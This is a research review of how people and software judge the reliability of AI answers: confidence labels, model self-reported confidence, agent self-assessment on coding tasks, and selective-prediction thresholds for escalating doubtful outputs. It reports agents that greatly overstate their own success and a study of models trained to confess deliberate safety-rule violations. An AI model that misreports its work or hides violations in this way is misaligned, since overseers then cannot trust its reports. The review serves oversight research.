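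In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a more prominent confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing.

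Before learning which answers were right, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, an equally small difference. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55 for telling right answers from wrong ones, close to the roughly 0.59 for people reading ordinary explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study. The type of indicator explained less than half a percent of the variation in trust.

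Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, but the answer's correctness had a very large one (*d* = 1.9). Trust fell further when the chatbot had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues interpret this as people judging confident errors more harshly, though part of the difference may be because people who saw high confidence started with more trust.

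A confidence label unsurprisingly stops mattering once people know the answer, and Rechkemmer and Yin had already found that observed accuracy outweighs confidence. But an overseer who accepts an answer without checking it acts on the first impression, before knowing whether the answer is right. The experiment also can't show how labels affect decisions, because participants made no decisions and each saw only one answer.

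More detailed marking does not necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty about relations made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves.

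### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to judge it and escalate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects that choice. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI, which was nearly always wrong.

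In one of the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. The last three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. When it was, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's advice without asking for it.

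| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

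Across the three experiments, when no money was at stake, AI advice lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI's replies came from a stored set of 18, three for each question, and at most two of them would have counted as correct. Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored about 11% at best, so most participants seem to have done little but copy the AI. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI somewhat less and made those with access to it more accurate, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

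In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With no money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. With money at stake, the averages were 38 and 74. Since a right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI were generally right to answer given their confidence, but their confidence was much too high. Based on the table, they would have lost about 38 cents on average over six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without AI and nothing for someone who always declined to answer.

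Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI advice lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. The confidence ratings point to a simpler explanation, that people kept much the same threshold and the advice raised their confidence above it. If so, urging overseers to admit ignorance would do little good, because they don't feel ignorant. They would need evidence about whether the answer is correct.

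Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used questions that their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much AI harms people's answers in general. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often got the same questions right. With an AI that is usually right, people would usually do better to answer than to say "I don't know". Participants also couldn't know that these questions were exceptions, so if chatbots had helped them on other questions, deferring was reasonable. The experiments do show that when people get a plausible answer without any sign of doubt, they rarely decline to answer, even if the advice is bad. Nobody has yet tested whether they would decline as rarely when the advice is mostly good.

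Advice that is mostly good can still raise confidence more than it should. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. The advice consisted of GPT-4 plans from which the researchers had removed one key step each. When they randomly assigned 300 people to see the advice or not, those who saw it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the removed step.

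## How well language models and agents predict their own errors

In Steyvers and colleagues' study, a chatbot's internal probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than readers of its prose could. Instead of relying on prose, an overseer can use software to obtain a confidence score from a language model in several ways, then recalibrate that score against a track record. Recalibration can't fix a score that separates right answers from wrong ones poorly, so the value of each method depends mainly on its AUROC, which measures that separation.

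### Four ways to get a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one.

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for a number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model writes the number after its reasoning and its answer, so both influence it. But the number is also generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the model's internal probabilities. Asking works with any chatbot, though some replies contain no number that software can read. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models under several phrasings of each task. Under one phrasing, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in fewer than 1% of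 its replies on two of five benchmarks. Under three other phrasings, it usually gave one.

A second method uses token probabilities. If the answer is the number of a multiple-choice option, its probability can serve as the score. For a longer answer, the score can be the product of all its token probabilities, but a correct answer worded in an unusual way then gets a low score. Many closed models don't expose these probabilities. The scores also depend on how analysts rescale the probabilities of the valid options, a choice that changed the ECE by 15 percentage points on average in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study.

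Steyvers and colleagues got their score for trivia answers using a third method, P(True), which uses the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. When researchers can't see the probabilities, they ask the model to state its confidence as a number instead.

The last method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compute how often the answers match:

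$$s=\frac{\text{number of repeated answers that match the original}}{\text{number of repeated answers}}$$

This method needs no access to the model's internals, but every repetition takes as much compute as a new answer. Three repetitions also give only four possible scores.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared three of these methods on 99 trivia questions.

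| Confidence score | DeepSeek Flash: AUROC | DeepSeek Flash: ECE (points) | Claude Sonnet 5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5: ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.96 | 2.9 | 0.94 | 4.8 |
| Number given afterwards, for whether the answer is true | 0.92 | 13.3 | 0.96 | 7.5 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.77 | 6.4 | 0.79 | 14.4 |

Agreement did worst because models repeat their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three extra answers contained the same error. With so few errors, the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Meyer and colleagues rechecked only the answers that the benchmark marked wrong, so any wrong answers it had marked right stayed in the data as successes.

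Asking a model the same question more times may help predict its errors. In one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), agreement across ten answers had an AUROC of 0.92 for the model Qwen3.5, against 0.83 for its stated confidence. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence did slightly better, at 0.90 against 0.87. An overseer would have to test both methods on the model and questions at hand.

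The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold because of the rewording alone. A correction fitted to one prompt may therefore not work for another.

### What recalibration leaves unrepaired

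Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, show unusually clearly how much calibration and discrimination can differ. They gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. One was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For the other, they showed each model its answer in a separate request and had it choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (0% to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%).

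They then used 1,000 other questions to recalibrate both scores. They used isotonic regression for stated confidence and temperature scaling for the probabilities.

| Model | Stated confidence: ECE before → after (points) | Stated confidence: AUROC | Probabilities: ECE before → after (points) | Probabilities: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.6 → 0.1 | 0.55 | 25.7 → 3.7 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.1 → 1.8 | 0.53 | 38.8 → 3.3 | 0.63 |
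| DeepSeek 671B | 15.9 → 3.2 | 0.56 | 24.2 → 10.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 18.7 → 0.5 | 0.60 | 29.0 → 7.9 | 0.70 |

Choosing a score by its ECE after recalibration would favor stated confidence for all four models, even though it has the lower AUROC for each. GPT-4o's recalibrated stated confidence is close to that of System A from the first section, which gave every answer 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time. *Confidence Comes from Experience* leaves ECE out of its ranking of methods because a correction that flattens the scores can bring ECE close to zero.

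The difference in AUROC matters a great deal to an overseer. GPT-4o answered 64% of the questions correctly. Suppose an overseer can check 57% of its answers and has to accept the rest. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves, accepting the answers with the highest probabilities would give an accuracy of about 82% among those accepted. Accepting those with the highest stated confidence would give about 67%, hardly better than the 64% expected from choosing at random.

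Kumaran and colleagues also let the models decline to answer. GPT-4o answered 43% of the questions and got 69% of those right, so its choice of what to answer was a much weaker filter than its probabilities could have been. The probabilities' exact AUROC is uncertain, because the paper gives higher values, 0.81 to 0.90, for the step that fitted the temperatures. On the main questions, though, the probabilities beat stated confidence for every model.

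GPT-4o chose poorly even though it was using its confidence: in all four models, both scores helped to predict which questions the model would decline. For Gemma, the researchers also changed the confidence directly. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and subtracted the average for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model decline less, and subtracting it made the model decline more. Confidence controlled whether the model answered but had little to do with whether the answer was right. Across the range they tried, the share of questions declined went from 66.5% to 7.0%, while accuracy on the answered questions only fell from 59% to 54%.

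A threshold written into a prompt is also unreliable. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given percentage. A model that was 80% confident and followed this exactly would decline only when the threshold was above 80%. DeepSeek was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 76%, but GPT-4o reached that point at 46%. Gemma hardly ever declined until the researchers reworded the instruction. An overseer who wants a particular threshold should have software apply it to the model's confidence score.

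### Newer models and harder questions

The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested are now old, and they were at a disadvantage because they answered without reasoning. Newer models can do far better, at least on trivia that they answer correctly more than 90% of the time, where Meyer and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96 for stated confidence. Results on other material are mixed. In three of the tests in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.84 and 0.90, with an ECE of 4 to 6 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash's had AUROCs of 0.59, 0.77 and 0.88, with an ECE of 11 to 14 points. Its ECE was lowest in the test where its AUROC was 0.59.

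Part of this variation probably comes from the questions. If a test mixes very easy questions with very hard ones, a model can get a high AUROC just by giving lower confidence on the hard ones. That is useful to an overseer whose cases vary as much in difficulty, but it is weak evidence that the model can spot its errors in a batch of uniformly difficult cases.

Hard questions also make models overconfident. The five main models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested got 16% to 29% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, but their average stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. On easier tests, stated confidence was often at least as well calibrated as the models' token probabilities.

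The best-known calibration figures for leading models come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a leaderboard based on 2,500 questions written by subject experts. Each model states its confidence in its answers, and the leaderboard reports the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. In August 2025, these errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. The most accurate model got 25% right and had an error of 50. The model with the lowest error got 20% right, so its average confidence was at most about 54%.

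These figures exaggerate how overconfident the models were in ordinary use. The exam included only questions that several leading models had got wrong, so a model that was well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident here. Calibration error also depends on accuracy. A model that stated 85% confidence on every question would have an error of 60 points if it got 25% right and 10 points if it got 75% right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases.

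Yona and colleagues argue that language models make fewer factual errors than they used to mainly because they encode more facts, and much less because they have got better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

### Agents that expect to succeed

An agent, such as a program that edits code and runs commands, can take hundreds of steps before it produces anything to accept or reject. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict whether such work will succeed. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that typically require changes to several files. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the chance of success.

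The researchers asked for this estimate before the work began, at three points during it, and after it ended. In a final variant, they told the model to look for bugs in the finished code before estimating. The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the task | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
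| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Afterwards | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Afterwards, after looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate made before or after the work was far too high. Gemini solved 22% of the tasks but predicted a 77% success rate after seeing the finished code. Estimates fell during the work, but by about as much on successful tasks as on failed ones. Claude's average estimate fell below its true success rate between the halfway and three-quarter points, but its AUROC was 0.52 at both points, barely better than chance at telling successes from failures. Once the model saw finished code, its average estimate rose back from 17% to 61%.

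For all three models, the AUROC was higher before the task than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the model from how difficult the task is. With only 100 tasks and so few successes, none of these differences is statistically reliable. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for the AUROC before the task runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

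Looking for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points and improved the ECE of all three models. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line change that was supposed to add a field to some search results. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave 25%. The change failed. The improvement in ECE alone doesn't show whether looking for bugs helped the models tell good code from bad or just made them less confident about everything.

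Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates by about the same amount on successful tasks (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). Recalibrating its ordinary estimates gave an expected calibration error of 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug-hunting estimates. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These larger drops on failures suggest that looking for bugs helped both models tell failures from successes, but the differences could be due to chance. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

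Recalibration wouldn't make these estimates useful for accepting code unchecked. With an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%, if an overseer accepted only the fifth of GPT-5.2-Codex's work that it was most confident in, about 44% of that work would be right, again assuming bell curves. Asking several models didn't solve the problem either. When asked before the task, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

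Newer agents solve more of these tasks, which narrows the gap between predicted and actual success even if their estimates don't improve. The AUROC is therefore the figure to measure again for these agents.

### What weak discrimination costs

In Yona and colleagues' simulation from the first section, cutting errors from 25% of questions to 5% meant losing 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. In the studies they reviewed, AUROCs for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

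At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and the remaining 59% would go to a reviewer. The 5% understates the risk to an overseer who accepts the model's answers unchecked, because it is a share of all questions, including those where the model withheld its answer. About 12% of the answers it gives are wrong, a figure called the selective risk.

How much would it take to bring the selective risk itself down to 5%? Yona and colleagues drew the scores of right and wrong answers from two simple distributions, Beta(1.8, 1) and Beta(1, 1.3). With these, accepting every answer whose score is above $t$ gives

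$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{0.25\,(1-t)^{1.3}}{0.25\,(1-t)^{1.3}+0.75\,(1-t^{1.8})}$$

Selective risk is the share of questions with an accepted wrong answer, divided by the share with any accepted answer. A selective risk of 10% requires a threshold that rejects about 75% of the right answers, and 5% requires one that rejects about 97%. The 97% figure depends heavily on how the simulation distributes the very highest scores, and a real model's distribution could be better or worse. Still, the simulation shows how quickly the share of right answers rejected rises once the easy errors are gone.

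Real models show the same trade-off. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, Yona and colleagues found that most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors. The models that refused more often made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors. When GPT-4o could decline to answer in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 64% to 30%, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose by only five percentage points.

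Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to separate truths from errors perfectly. A model can't report an error if nothing inside it marks the answer as one. Some evidence supports the conjecture. Probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, often fail on new kinds of question. Yona and colleagues also cite work by Manas Joglekar and others, who trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules and found that the training did not carry over to factual errors.

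Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96, which is evidence against a permanent limit. The loss becomes negligible in the simulation at about that level, which Yona and colleagues considered far beyond any existing method for questions that depend on knowledge. But the measurements are based on 17 errors in easy trivia. If AUROCs were as high on difficult questions, the case for a permanent limit would be much weaker.

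### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose a way around the trade-off. A model can give a doubtful answer and indicate how doubtful it is, instead of stating it as fact or withholding it. They call this faithful uncertainty, and define it by comparing two numbers for each claim $A$ that the model makes.

The first is the model's intrinsic confidence, which comes from asking the question again $k$ times:

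$$\text{conf}(A)=1-\frac{\text{number of repeated answers that contradict } A}{k}$$

The second, $\text{dec}(A)$, is how decisive the wording is, meaning the chance of being true that a reader would give the claim from the language alone. In practice, another language model estimates it. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between the two:

$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\text{average of }\bigl|\text{dec}(A)-\text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

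Suppose a model answers that a man was born in 1961, but four out of ten repeated answers give a different year. Its intrinsic confidence is 60%. "Probably 1961" is faithful if readers take it to mean about 60%. "He was born in 1961" is off by 35 points if readers take it to mean 95%. One version of this measure gives equal weight to all levels of confidence. Wording unrelated to intrinsic confidence scores 0.5 on that version, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

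Faithfulness compares a model's wording with its own behaviour, so it can be checked without knowing the right answer. This makes it easier to train and test than calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy. Faithful wording would also help the people in Steyvers and colleagues' study, who had only the wording to rely on.

Wording that faithfully reflects a model's consistency helps an overseer much less when the model makes confident errors. Yona and colleagues accept that a model will sometimes be consistently wrong, and they call these cases "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can remove. For 6 of the 17 errors in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, all the repeated answers agreed with the wrong answer, so perfectly faithful wording would have presented those six as certain.

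Faithful wording also can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the agreement it reflects. In that test, agreement was the weakest of the three scores, so rewriting the models' stated confidence to match it would have made their errors harder to find. Three repetitions measure agreement only crudely, and the loss might be smaller with more. An overseer with software can compute agreement directly and then use a track record to find out how often unanimous answers are wrong, which the wording can't show.

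### Training models to state accurate confidence

If prompts and corrections leave discrimination weak, training might improve it. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that models often start out with good information about their own uncertainty and lose some of it when they are trained to follow instructions. Ordinary rewards do not help preserve it. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely, but if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence.

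Mehul Damani and others, whose work Kaddour and colleagues cite, add a reward for calibration. A simple reward of this kind subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score:

$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\bigr]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

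The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the answer's chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. More accurate answers also get a higher reward, because the average reward at $c = p$ is $p^2$, which increases with $p$. A model can't do better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0%, because its reward would be zero.

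Averaged over many answers, this reward is the success rate minus the Brier score, so it depends on both calibration and discrimination. The three systems from the first section are each right 80% of the time but would earn different rewards. System A, which gives the same accurate confidence for every answer, would earn 0.640. System B, which separates right from wrong answers but is miscalibrated, would earn 0.648, and System C, the recalibrated version of B, would earn 0.694. Training with this reward therefore encourages a model to separate right from wrong answers, even though a constant confidence can minimize ECE. The reward also scores the model's current answers. Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed set of examples teaching a model to write "I don't know" goes out of date as the model learns new facts.

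Even with this reward, a model can do no better than state its average success rate if nothing in the question, the reasoning or the activations distinguishes its errors from its right answers. One measure of how much information is available comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who trained a probe on Gemma's activations to predict whether its answer was right. The probe's best AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the token probabilities.

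Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, had more success on other tasks. Without changing the language models, they trained a separate classifier on the models' activations to predict whether each output was correct. They compared scores by the quality of the resulting decisions, averaged over tasks that require anything from low to high confidence. This measure is 1 if the overseer trusts every correct output and no incorrect one, and 0 if the overseer does the reverse.

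| Task (average of six models) | Raw probabilities | Recalibrated probabilities | Best classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement came from recalibration, because these decisions compare the score with a threshold. Adding the activations helped further on tool calls and exam questions, but almost not at all on summaries. On tool calls, the best classifier led to better decisions than the recalibrated probabilities, even though it was slightly worse calibrated.

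An overseer who has enough marked cases and access to the model's activations can therefore use a track record to train a new score, not just to recalibrate an existing one. The new score can better separate correct answers from errors. Most users of closed models can't access the activations, so only the model's developer can train such a score for them.

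## Systems that accept confident answers and escalate the rest

Whatever score an overseer uses, someone has to decide how high it must be for an answer to go unchecked. The rule in the first section sets that threshold by weighing the harm from errors against the effort of reviews. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer, to work by Chow in 1957.

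However, the harm from an error or an escalation can be hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot handing a car back to its driver. The paper's method instead lets the user set an acceptable error rate, then accepts as many answers as that rate allows. It does this through selective prediction, which accepts only answers whose confidence score passes a threshold.

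### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of answers accepted, and usually raises the selective risk, the error rate among those accepted. The risk–coverage curve, which *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. System B from the first section has only two confidence levels, so its curve has two points, 1% risk at 60% coverage and 20% risk at full coverage.

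Accuracy can be compared fairly only between systems that answer the same share of questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. The paper compares a model trained to withhold doubtful answers with the original, untrained model, whose answers had to pass a separate threshold. At equal coverage, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions that the trained model declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined using the separate threshold with the best score. The trained model's remaining advantage came from giving more right answers. An overseer therefore loses little by keeping the threshold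 outside the model, where it is easy to adjust.

To summarise the whole curve, researchers often use the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains. Errors near the top of the ranking weigh very heavily in this average. Among 1,000 answers, a wrong answer in first place counts about eleven times as much as one in 500th place, because it makes up a large share of the accepted answers when there are only a few. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the accepted errors by all cases, accepted or not, which cuts that ratio to two. For a model with accuracy $a$, the area under this generalised curve is

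$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

Lower is better. System A scores 0.100, while Systems B and C both score 0.043, because correcting B's labels leaves its ranking unchanged.

### Choosing the threshold from a record

The curve from past cases shows roughly where to put the threshold, but a low error rate in a small sample may be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. In outline, the procedure is:

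1. Collect answers that somebody has marked right or wrong, and sort them by score, highest first.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers above it, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Find the upper bound $b$ on the true error rate, which is the rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would turn up with only a small probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta$$

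4. Keep the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target.

With no errors and $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives the rule of three. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 marked answers, wants an error rate of at most 5%, and sets $\delta$ at 5%:

| Highest-scoring answers accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
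| 700 | 30 | 4.3% | 5.8% |

Going by observed error rates, the overseer would accept 700 answers. The bound allows only 600.

Trying many thresholds creates a further problem, because each one has its own chance of passing by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this by dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds they test. Their search repeatedly halves the range, so for 1,000 cases it tests about ten thresholds, each at 0.5%. At that level, the bound for the top 600 rises to 5.7%, and the overseer could accept only the top 400. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) avoids the division by starting from the strictest threshold, loosening it step by step and stopping at the first failure. In the example, this accepts the top 600. The first threshold must cover enough answers to be able to pass, which for this target means at least 59 with no errors.

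These steps use only the order of the scores, not their size. If every score were 30 points lower, the threshold would be 30 points lower too, and the overseer would accept the same answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore require a good ranking, not true probabilities. An overseer can use a badly calibrated score if there is a record to set the threshold with. If the scores discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers, the bound still holds, but the overseer may be able to accept very few answers.

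Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a network that correctly classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With a target error rate of 1% and $\delta$ at 0.1%, the method accepted 79% of new photographs, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. They also compared two ways of ranking answers on ImageNet, a harder collection. At 60% coverage, 10% of the accepted answers were wrong when ranked by the network's highest probability, compared with more than 20% when ranked by how much the output varied as random parts of the network were switched off.

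### A model that reads clinical trials

People who review medical research have to extract results from large numbers of trials, and checking every extraction takes time. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a small language model to extract these results. The model reads an article about a trial and classifies whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. Li tested it on 1,218 questions about 333 articles.

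The model got 89 of 1,218 questions wrong, or 7.31%. Accepting the 975 answers it was most confident in, or 80%, would let through 25 errors, an error rate of 2.56%. The other 243 answers, which would be escalated, contained 64 errors, or about one in four. The model was well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.7 percentage points, but this division is useful because its confidence tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The area under its generalised curve was 0.0105, which implies an AUROC of about 0.88.

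By the formula above, 25 errors in 975 answers are compatible with a true error rate as high as 3.6%. The top 427 answers had no errors, but by the rule of three their true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. Choosing that group after seeing the finished curve weakens the bound, because the rule assumes a group chosen in advance. Several questions also concern the same article, so the 427 answers provide less evidence than 427 independent ones would.

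Li also tried sending doubtful answers to Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general model not trained for this task. Sending it the 243 least confident answers would have raised the errors among them from 64 to 76. Low confidence had correctly marked the difficult questions, but Gemma did even worse on them. Sending only the least confident 10% raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

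A threshold may work well by luck on the cases used to choose it, so the usual protection is to test it on different cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *READY or Not* with AI agents that answer audit questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed kidney injury after a scan. For each agent, they looked for the policy for accepting or escalating answers that would reach a required accuracy with the least clinician review, then tested it unchanged on new cases. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 alone would not have shown which needed more review. They were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

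### What conformal risk control guarantees

The bound used so far limits the chance that an overseer ends up with a bad threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method with a different guarantee. Each marked case gets a loss, which here is 1 if the overseer would accept a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With $n$ marked cases and a target of $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

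$$\frac{\text{accepted errors}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The extra 1 counts the next case as an accepted error. With 1,000 marked cases and a target of 2%, the method allows up to 19 accepted errors. In the earlier table, it would accept fewer than the top 600 cases, because those contain 20 errors.

The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most $\alpha$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this expectation is over both the new case and the marked sample. If many overseers each collected their own sample and set their own threshold, their error rates would average at most 2%, but some would have a higher rate. An overseer can't tell from the method whether their own rate is above 2%, and the method provides no separate guarantee for any particular kind of case.

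The 2% is also a share of all cases, including the escalated ones. If the overseer accepts half of the answers, 2% of all cases is 4% of those accepted. The method can't simply target the selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, because its proof holds only if the loss never increases when the threshold becomes stricter. A stricter threshold never adds accepted errors, but it can raise the selective risk if it removes mostly correct answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can increase, provided that the chosen threshold is stable, which roughly means that one more case would hardly change it.

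Finally, the new case must be exchangeable with the marked ones, meaning it could equally well have been one of them. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may not meet this condition.

### An overall bound that fails for a subgroup

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group of answers. If 90% of the accepted answers are easy and 3% of those are wrong, the overall error rate is only 5.7% even when 30% of the remaining answers are wrong.

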